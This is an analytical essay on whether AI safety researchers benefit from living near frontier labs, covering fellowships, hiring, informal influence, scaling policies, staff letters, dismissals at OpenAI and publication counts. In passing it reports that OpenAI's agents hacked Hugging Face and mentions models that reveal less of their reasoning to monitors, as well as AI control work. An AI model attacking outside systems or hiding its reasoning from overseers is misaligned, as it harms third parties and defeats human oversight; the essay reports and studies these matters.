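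Nobody seems to have published a study that follows AI safety researchers before and after a move, or compares those who moved with similar people who did not. The existing evidence is testimony, such as the MIRI employee's account of how organisations in Berkeley got started, and much of it comes from people who chose to live there. Better evidence would not be hard to get. A shared office with more qualified applicants than desks could assign some desks by lottery, then check two years later what the applicants who won and lost had produced and whom they had worked with. Funders spend millions of dollars a year on such offices, so even a small trial could pay for itself.

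## How people are hired into frontier labs

For many newcomers, the most practical reason to live near a frontier lab is the hope of working at one. They often start with a course, then spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor, and perhaps do a longer fellowship. By the time they apply for a job, they have some research to show and someone who can vouch for them. Much of this training takes place in Berkeley and London, but people who live elsewhere can do some of it.

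### From a course to a fellowship

Courses such as the ARENA bootcamp in London teach programmers the basic machine learning skills that safety research requires, and anyone can read ARENA's materials online. Newcomers then need to show that they can do research, which is hard to do alone.

MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Each round has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The summer 2026 round ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. Fellows got a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, travel, a research manager and $12,000 for compute, enough to rent a machine with eight H200 processors for about ten days at AWS's August rate. For its first autumn round, MATS cut the programme to ten weeks, paid $5,000 a month and raised the compute budget to $8,000 a month. It also added tracks for biosecurity and for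 people who want to found organisations.

The mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as from METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A fellow whose mentor is willing to work remotely can therefore spend three months on a project with a lab researcher without living near the lab.

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own safety fellowships, and Anthropic's accepts people who work remotely in the United States. These fellowships let a company see someone's work for months before deciding whether to offer them a job. Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley, runs the Astra safety fellowship. In London, LASR Labs puts newcomers into small teams that each write a paper.

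### Where the alumni went

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* by utilistrutil (2024) has the best-documented figures. It surveyed alumni of the first four MATS programmes, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who responded, 78% said they were working on alignment or control, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews.

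Those 72 respondents were only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni, and about 56 of the 72 said they did this work. The true share among all alumni was therefore between 36%, if no one who ignored the survey did this work, and 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply.

Later figures look similar. MATS reported that of 36 fellows who stayed for a follow-on phase in spring 2024, 61% were working full-time on safety within five months, and another 22% did some safety-related work. In its advertisements for 2026, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable because they have had less time to find jobs, but it makes the 80% figure higher than it would be for all alumni.

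These percentages include people at non-profits and in government, and a third of the spring 2024 group were doing independent research, so none of them is a rate of hiring into frontier labs.

The alumni figures also don't measure how much the programme helped. MATS picks people who are already able and keen, and many of them would have found safety jobs without it. If, for example, 80% of alumni work in safety and 60% would have done so anyway, the programme made the difference for only 20%. When MATS surveyed its alumni again in late 2025, it also asked what had helped them. The 123 people who replied were disproportionately successful, and they could only guess how their careers would have gone without the programme.

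MATS could evaluate its programme better by comparing applicants who just missed a place with those who just got one. The two groups are probably much alike, so a large gap between them a few years later would be good evidence that the programme works. This comparison became easier in summer 2026, when MATS started reviewing applications centrally instead of leaving each research stream to choose its own fellows.

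### Moving before or after the offer

METR hires many of the same kinds of people as the labs' safety teams, and its job advertisements show when candidates need to be nearby. *Member of Technical Staff, Research* says that METR judges candidates mainly by work tests and usually adds an in-person trial, though it can be flexible about the trial. A researcher in Toronto could do the tests at home and fly to Berkeley for the trial. Another version, *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026), listed the job as on-site in Berkeley, and METR helps new staff relocate. Candidates therefore have to be willing to live in Berkeley, but they can wait for an offer before moving.

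This makes it easy to overestimate how much living in Berkeley improves her chances. People who have already moved there are willing to live there, while some equally good people elsewhere would turn down any job that required a move. The people in Berkeley would therefore get more of these jobs even if living there gave them no skills or contacts.

Referrals are a better argument for being near the labs. METR's advertisement for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, presumably because METR expects people who know the field to find candidates its advertisements miss. But the most useful referral comes from someone who has seen the candidate work, such as a MATS mentor, who may have supervised her by video call from another country. Someone who met her at a party in Berkeley can give METR only her name and a good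 first impression.

She may meet such people more easily in a shared office. Constellation holds weekly seminars and says that some papers exist only because their authors met there. Its website quotes Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, who found the network "very valuable" for his career and says that conversations there shaped his views on which research matters. Constellation chose the quotation to advertise itself, and nobody knows how Marks's career would have gone without the office. Still, his is a plausible account of how being close to a network leads to a job.

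MATS has had remote fellows alongside those in Berkeley and London for years, so it could compare how often fellows in each group go on to work at a lab. The comparison would be imperfect, because mentors decide where fellows work and some remote fellows have families or visa problems that also limit which jobs they can take. It would still be better evidence of whether being near labs helps than a single success rate for all fellows.

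### How much of the field works inside labs

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* cites a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson of about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' staff of more than 11,000. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count seems to predate much of Anthropic's recent growth, and the companies may not agree on what counts as safety work. The 373 would be a third of the estimated 1,100 or so safety staff worldwide, but only roughly, because the two counts define safety staff differently.

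In a forum argument about whether effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders belong to the same group, one participant gave a much higher estimate, claiming that more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism work for Anthropic. Another participant doubted this, especially if it included non-technical staff. The first replied that the estimate came from spreadsheets kept over several years and checked informally with other people, and gave a best guess of about 55%. A count based on organisations with full-time safety employees produced a figure substantially above half, which the first participant considered too high.

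This estimate covers only safety people connected with effective altruism, and it counts those the participant considers more talented as more than one person. People who repeat it as "half the field works at Anthropic" leave out both qualifications. If Anthropic had ten researchers who each counted as three, and other organisations had thirty who each counted as one, Anthropic would employ a quarter of the people but half of the "talent". The weights are one person's judgement, and nobody else can check them without the spreadsheets.

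Olson's count implies a much smaller share. If OpenAI had about 200 of the 373, Anthropic can't have had more than about 170, which is less than a sixth of the field. Growth since then and different definitions could explain part of the gap. The forum estimate is more useful as evidence that a well-connected person thinks Anthropic has hired an extraordinary share of the best people.

Another forum exchange somewhat supports that impression. Someone involved in hiring at METR named 30 people at Anthropic who had previously spent years on technical safety work elsewhere, and expected to be wrong about only two or so. The same person thought only two or three METR employees had worked full-time on technical safety before joining. A critic responded by naming 14 METR staff who had been around the field for years, so such counts depend heavily on who qualifies. Both agreed, though, that METR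 had taken fewer people from the field than Anthropic had. A third participant thought Google DeepMind had done less harm to the supply of researchers than Anthropic, partly because many of its staff prefer to live in London.

### The argument over working at a lab

Supporters of working at a lab say it gives researchers access to unreleased models, compute and skilled colleagues. They also think an insider's research is more likely to be used, because her manager's job includes making the case for it, while an outsider depends on someone at the lab reading her paper, believing it and having time to act on it. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, outside research may not reach the labs in time. Lab experience is also useful in later jobs, including at organisations that check the labs.

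However, Redwood Research, which is outside the labs, developed AI control, a way of containing untrustworthy models, and labs later adopted it. A researcher at a lab might have struggled to get permission to spend a year on something so speculative. Labs also restrict what employees can publish and say. Joe Carlsmith, who left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he speaks only for himself. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. That may have been a courtesy, but an independent critic wouldn't need to do it.

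The most serious objection is that safety staff help labs build dangerous systems faster. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Some people who start in safety move to other work. MATS lists three alumni from its early programmes who worked on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. Three is a small number, but there may be others who didn't answer the survey.

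Opponents also worry that lab employees gradually adopt their employer's view of the risks. Employees often own shares, and their friends and colleagues tend to be more optimistic than outsiders. An Anthropic employee wrote on a forum that he rarely thinks about his shares when he argues for something that would cost the company money, and that social and professional surroundings seem to distort people's judgement far more. People are poor judges of their own biases, but if he is right, someone who works at a non-profit in Berkeley and spends her weekends with Anthropic staff is exposed to some of the same bias.

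*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) complicates this. Joe Benton says that many of his colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building but felt unable to act on their fears. They stayed because they thought less careful people would replace them if they left. He moved to METR because he doubts that the public will demand restraint while only the companies can see how fast AI is advancing.

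How much the field loses when a lab hires a safety researcher depends on whether the lab is short of posts or of qualified people. If it has ten safety posts and a hundred good applicants, a researcher who accepts an offer mostly displaces the next-best candidate, who can then work at a non-profit. But if the lab hires everyone who meets its standard, each person who joins is one fewer for other employers. Many more people want to join the labs' safety teams than get in, which suggests a shortage of posts, while the labs' high pay and fast hiring suggest a shortage of qualified people. Both shortages can exist at different levels of skill, so a new graduate's choice may matter less to the field than an experienced researcher's.

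### METR's trouble finding staff

Outside evaluators need the same experienced people that the labs want. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported in 2026 that METR, which then had about 35 employees, was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had plenty of money. The report relies on one person's account, an interview that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gave to Business Insider. Barnes is well placed to know about METR's vacancies, but she also had a reason to publicise them.

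METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) sounds more cheerful. It thanks candidates for their strong interest and says METR hired excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes. This doesn't contradict Barnes, because an organisation can have many applicants and still find that too few pass its tests.

Low salaries are probably not the main problem. The job METR advertised in March paid between $285,548 and $503,116 a year, and METR says its base pay is competitive with the top labs'. But a non-profit can't offer shares, and an early employee of Anthropic may have shares worth far more than any METR salary. METR also chose to base the job near OpenAI and Anthropic. That makes it easier to recruit people who leave the labs, but METR has to compete with the labs for everyone else, and it loses people who would do the work from Toronto or Edinburgh.

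Some researchers choose METR over a lab. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Benton left Anthropic for METR at about the same time. Two people are a noticeable gain for a staff of 35, and both had recent experience inside a lab, so the labs had in effect trained some of the people who now evaluate them. METR also employs several other former lab employees, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

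Researchers whom evaluators hire from labs can bring a conflict of interest. METR refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, but a researcher who leaves a lab may still own shares in it. The evaluator then has to make sure she sells them or keep her away from reviews of her old employer, where her knowledge would be most useful.

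## Informal influence between the safety community and the labs

People who want safety work near the labs often expect informal contact to influence what companies do. For example, a researcher who leaves a lab to work for an evaluator may still ask one former colleague to read a draft, hear from another that he is worried about a coming release, and see both socially. This contact leaves few records, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who described it later, often during a dispute.

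Private warnings and draft reviews are the easiest forms of informal influence to trace. Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR and Redwood Research took comments from OpenAI on their report about the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, the organisations had already agreed to work together. Friendship matters more without such an agreement, because a warning from a stranger is easy to ignore.

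### A day at Constellation

Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, deliberately brings together people from the safety community and the labs. By its own count, it hosts more than 200 "individual researchers and organizations". That figure combines people and groups, so it doesn't show how many people work there.

One of its events, Unsupervised Learning 2.0, was an invitation-only day for researchers from frontier companies and some independent groups. Of the 16 speakers on the schedule, 11 worked for AI companies, including five at Anthropic. The others came from METR, Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute. An OpenAI employee and an Anthropic employee were due to discuss what a company's written rules for very capable models should contain. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, had a session on his plan for reducing the risk from misaligned models. Every session was optional, and the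 organisers left time for private meetings.

An outsider can learn more about which measures a lab would accept from an afternoon at an invitation-only event with lab staff than from months of reading. But whether the event changed any decisions at a lab can't be judged from its schedule, and living in Berkeley is not enough to get invited.

### From a nonprofit's proposal to company policy

Responsible scaling policies are the clearest case of a company adopting an idea from a nearby nonprofit. Such a policy states how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that became METR in December 2023. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders.

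Anthropic's responsible scaling policy provides some of the strongest evidence of informal influence. In an early version, Anthropic credited the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The first version is dated 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals explained the idea to the public in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), so Anthropic can't have learned of it from that page.

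Contact was only one reason for the adoption. The same passage mentions policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States, so Anthropic also had governments in mind. The proposal was also easy for a company to accept, because a developer could adopt such a policy without slowing down that year. In *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, a repost of the original explanation, ARC Evals says it wanted policies that "aren't unduly burdensome" and that let development continue when it is safe.

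Anthropic's version defined four AI Safety Levels, according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, and other companies later published their own documents under various names. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each level required specific protections, and that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate ones in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. By then the idea no longer depended on personal connections, since developers anywhere could read the published policies and some would have to follow the laws.

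On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that dropped its strictest promise, the pledge to pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company argued that, given the competition, blindly keeping a promise to stop when proceeding was dangerous wouldn't make the world safer. The new version also gave outside reviewers a formal place in the policy. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists external review, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

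Personal contact explains why Anthropic moved first and why its policy took the form it did. It doesn't explain the reversal, because METR was still across the bay and its staff still knew people at Anthropic. The competition had changed since 2023, as had the amount of revenue a pause would cost. Contact didn't prevent the reversal, even though some employees had personally vouched for the pledge. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic staff had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited the critic to hold the company to it.

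Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, also came from this network. He had promoted "if-then commitments" of this kind before he joined Anthropic, but by 2026 he thought the strategy of making specific commitments had been a mistake. He was not at the company when it made them.

### A few worried people inside

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood argued in 2025 that a company in a hurry might contain only a handful of people who are seriously worried about losing control of its models, and that outsiders should prepare to help them. Such a group couldn't stop a release, but it might get permission for measures that use little compute and don't get in colleagues' way, such as a program that checks what the company's AI agents have been doing. The insiders would have little time for research, so outsiders could develop the program, test it on open-weight models and hand over a working version.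 The outsiders would need enough contact to know what would fit the company's systems.

The argument depends on safety measures that take little money or effort being worth having. If only an expensive slowdown would make the models safe, ten people with a monitoring program won't achieve much, and their presence may make the company look more careful than it is.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, AI workers were discussing models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August,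 Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

An outsider's paper thus reached the top of the company quickly because an insider took it there. It is less clear whether the paper changed any model. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also warned of a race to build models that nobody can monitor. In October, OpenAI said it agreed that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, but it did not announce such a commitment.

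### The letter that the chief executive signed

A week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

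*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, 28 July, has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter stayed anonymous. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz relays a count from that evening, by which 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, which showed more than 10,000 people at OpenAI. The company reportedly planned to have only 8,000 by the end of the year, so its true share was probably higher.

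Anthropic has the closest ties to the safety community, and its high share of signatories fits the idea that those ties matter. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, which must have made signing easier for its employees.

For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence that staff can push their managers. Both companies endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its language. Both had also called in June for a coordinated way to slow development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A reader of Mowshowitz's post compared the letter with the one from 2023 in which OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring Altman back. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that more than 700 of the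 770 employees signed the 2023 letter. The board could hardly run the company without them, whereas the 2026 letter put no such pressure on anyone.

Staff sometimes ask for things their managers may not want. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an appeal for limits on military AI, published while both companies were reportedly negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Such a letter is a better test of staff influence than a request managers already support, because the company would have to give something up to agree to it.

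According to The AI Daily Brief, the most common complaint about "Pacing the Frontier" was that the signatories could simply stop. The letter's answer is that competition punishes any company or country that slows down alone. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter but thought it played down the danger. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter that used the word "stop". Influence therefore ran both ways. Outside groups got more than a thousand insiders to support preparations for a slowdown, and at least one of the companies influenced how strongly the letter was worded.

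Amodei and Altman went further in September, when both called for slower development, but much else had happened by then. In late August, METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. The report shook Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who resigned days later with a public warning that drew wide attention. Because the report was public, Coxon didn't need a personal connection to METR to read it. Inside OpenAI, however, at least one employee had argued for giving METR more access while it was gathering the evidence.

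### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That employee was Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. OpenAI dismissed him on 1 October, together with Balesni and Jasmine Wang, another safety researcher, who had signed the July letter.

The dismissals followed an inquiry into how The Information had learned about Astra's design. The Journal reports that OpenAI's security team called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of leaking to Greenblatt, and found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and all three deny sharing any outside the company.

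Korbak and Balesni link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared his proposal with Greenblatt, but says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.

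Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that they broke the policies more than once and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason they were fired. The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled because it generally keeps employment matters private.

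Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. A company has good reason to protect the design of its best model, and an employer that says little may be sparing its former staff embarrassment or may have little to say. OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

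The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November.

Informal contact may suffer even if OpenAI's version is entirely correct, because it depends on what the remaining staff believe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance, and no survey of OpenAI's staff confirms their accounts. But their letter proposes written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, which is sensible whoever is right. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, replies that it would have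 said so in any case, and that only visible tolerance of critics would reassure people.

What put these conversations at risk was the employer's view of them, and living closer to the office would not have helped.

### Influence in the other direction

The same ties let labs influence the people who study them, most visibly through money. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the funder Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. Many Anthropic employees hold valuable shares and may become donors. Karnofsky used to lead Coefficient Giving under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are public, and people who trusted Anthropic to be careful had an honest reason to invest in it or work there. Still, a small group hoping for a grant can see that annoying a potential donor with ties to Anthropic could hurt its chances.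 METR turns down money from lab employees, but few groups have donors generous enough to let them do the same.

Moskovitz and others left private talks with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors'. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees have since said that Anthropic never made an explicit commitment, and without a written record nobody can settle who misunderstood whom. One forum writer remembers raising the matter with several employees at a company happy hour. They agreed that it was odd, but the conversation moved on without the written answer that a formal review would have required. The writer later regretted letting it drop.

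Critics also think the wish to be useful to labs shapes what researchers propose. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* objects to the name because it implies that scaling up is responsible, and suggests "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, as saying that people confused Anthropic's policy with the ideal one that ARC Evals had in mind. Defenders reply that a policy can't protect anyone if no company adopts it. Events partly support both sides, since the idea spread widely but the company that first promised to pause later dropped that promise.

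### Telling persuasion from capture

People who spend time with lab employees often come to agree with them more. They may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have been captured, meaning that they agree because they like the employees, need them or hear no other views. Persuasion and capture feel much the same to the person whose views have changed.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, was concerned at first when the company created a for-profit arm in 2019. Obsolete quotes two reasons he came to accept it. He had looked into the details and found many steps to protect the company's mission, and he was reassured that so many colleagues had raised the same worry. An outsider could have checked the first reason. The second depends on trusting colleagues, and it weakens when they leave, as most of OpenAI's more safety-conscious staff had done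 by 2024. Brundage left that October, partly because he wanted to be less biased, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*.

It is harder to tell whether Karnofsky changed his mind about commitments because he was persuaded. The change suited his employer, Anthropic, but that doesn't show his job influenced him, because competition really had grown. Persuasion would seem more likely if he had said in advance what would change his mind, or if people with no tie to Anthropic had reached the same view from the same facts.

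A group's record also helps show whether it is independent. METR has criticised Anthropic, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But METR and Redwood admitted that worries about future invitations influenced their Hugging Face report, which shows that the pressure exists even where it doesn't prevail.

A funder could test directly, and at low cost, whether friendships or financial ties with a lab bias reviewers. It could take a lab's written argument that a model is safe, remove everything that identifies the company, and give it to reviewers with and without such ties, telling half of each group which lab wrote it. If the reviewers with ties were more lenient only when they knew the lab's name, the ties would be the likely cause. If they were more lenient either way, they might know more about the subject, or they might have absorbed the lab's way of thinking so thoroughly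 that they favor its arguments even without knowing the source.

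## Which kinds of safety work need to be near a developer

Whether closeness to a lab helps depends on the kind of safety work. Friends at the lab help an engineer who trains its next model to behave well, but they may make a reviewer too lenient about its safety case. The table below shows what eight kinds of safety work require. "Needed" means the work mostly fails without the item, and "helpful" means the work goes better or faster with it. The records column covers training data, checkpoints, and logs of what models did inside the company. The last column gives the kind of nearness the work can't do without.

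| Work | Unreleased models | Training records and logs | Large compute | Daily contact with staff | Independence from the developer | Essential nearness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training of production models | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Unnecessary | Same organisation |
| Oversight of internal deployment | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Same organisation |
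| Incident investigation | Helpful | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Same organisation, briefly |
| Pre-release evaluation | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Unnecessary | Needed | Neither |
| Interpretability | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Neither |
| Theoretical alignment research | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful | Neither |
| Standards and law | Unnecessary | Helpful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed | Neither |
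| Public communication | Unnecessary | Helpful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed | Neither |

None of the eight kinds of safety work inherently requires being in the same city as a developer. Someone who trains production models will probably have to live near an office, but only because her employer wants her there, and that office may be in London or Zurich.

### The marks most open to dispute

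An outsider can invent a training method on a small open-weight model, but someone at the developer has to fit it into the main training run and check that it hasn't damaged anything else. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post, counts this as a benefit of working at a lab, since even unpublished research may end up in frontier models. The engineer doing this work doesn't need to be independent, because her job is to improve the model and other people can judge whether she succeeded.

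Oversight of internal deployment is harder, because it needs both inside access and independence. A company's staff have to run the monitoring systems every day, but someone independent has to check that the systems work and that staff respond to the alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor with that access could do some of this work from another country, though companies prefer to keep their internal logs on their own machines.

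Developers also test their own models before release, often very well, so the dispute over pre-release evaluation is about independence. Independence matters most when the results are reassuring, because readers have to trust that the tester tried hard to find problems. If she gets a model to write a working cyberattack, other experts can check the attack, so it hardly matters who employs her. Daily contact with the developer's staff matters much less than independence, as the UK AI Security Institute's work from London shows.

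Being near a developer is helpful but not essential for interpretability research. Researchers can do a great deal with open-weight models, but only a developer can confirm that a finding holds for its own closed model. Theorists need this proximity even less. A proof about when an AI agent would let people switch it off doesn't depend on any particular model, though talking to engineers can keep theorists from making unrealistic assumptions. Independence helps theorists mainly by letting them choose questions that no company would pay them to answer.

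People who write laws or inform the public don't need to read the records themselves, but they benefit when someone else has. For example, METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and a journalist in Nairobi could report that finding without seeing any internal test scores.

### Who publishes which research

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the newest large count, found that developers have not written most AI safety papers, which suggests that most safety research doesn't depend on being inside a developer. The study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts, and identified 2,328 as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

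A second search checked the papers' full text for links to a list of safety organisations, AI companies, training programmes and funders. It found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 available from 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations. Even allowing for that, more than four-fifths of the 2026 papers came from people with no visible tie to the labs or the safety community around them.

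Lab researchers often join work that others lead. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the papers but led only 42, fewer than the 48 credited to the MATS training programme. OpenAI staff appear on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. These collaborations are examples of network proximity, and much of the joint work can happen by video call.

The topics fit the table fairly well. Interpretability has the most papers, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457. Only 53 are about monitoring and nine about control, both of which are closely related to overseeing internal deployment. But a company that improves its monitoring may never write a paper about it, so the count doesn't measure how much of this work is done. The count also leaves out blog posts and reports, where many independent groups publish, and most law and policy research, which appears elsewhere.

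*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, or 3.1%. The other count gives 3.2% for the same years, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the samples share three conferences and both counts relied on language models. Silva also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which a researcher can compute anywhere with access to a model to test. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers.

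The labs have more influence than you would expect from their number of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies with 795 from six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The companies led in alignment and testing, while research on bias came mainly from universities. In a wider sample of papers on generative AI, the universities had 53 on misinformation and the companies had eight, after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors.

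Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because a paper about a famous product attracts attention whatever its quality. The study also left out non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. Still, it suggests that joining a lab makes a researcher's work more visible and may narrow what she works on.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is older but shows in more detail which research labs leave to others. It sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. None were about controlling untrusted models, a topic that labs took up later, or about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason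 to study such interactions. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Outsiders don't need to be near a lab to do the research that labs neglect, and it may be among the most valuable work they can do.

*What holds AI safety together?* examined co-authorship in 200 prominent papers from 2015 to 2025. The big labs published the most per institution but collaborated less widely than the leading universities. Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter who did most to connect otherwise separate groups. Most had changed employers in mid-career. This supports the idea that people who move between organisations keep the field connected, but the compilers chose the papers by hand. Some readers thought 200 papers were too few. One suspected that many papers from training programmes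 were missing, and suggested that universities might look so central partly because these programmes borrow mentors from other institutions.

Only one of the counts includes much detail on geography. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used a very broad definition of safety, found about 45,000 articles in English from 2018 to 2023. About 30% had authors at American organisations, 18% at European ones and 12% at Chinese ones, though some articles didn't give the authors' countries. Google published the most, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford. Carnegie Mellon, which is in Pittsburgh, about 3,600 kilometres from San Francisco, ranked first for highly cited articles.

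### Writing rules from published documents

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, for example, was written far from the labs, and both regulators and developers adopted it. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, to draft the Code. They published several drafts, took comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and finished in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it within weeks, but Meta refused.

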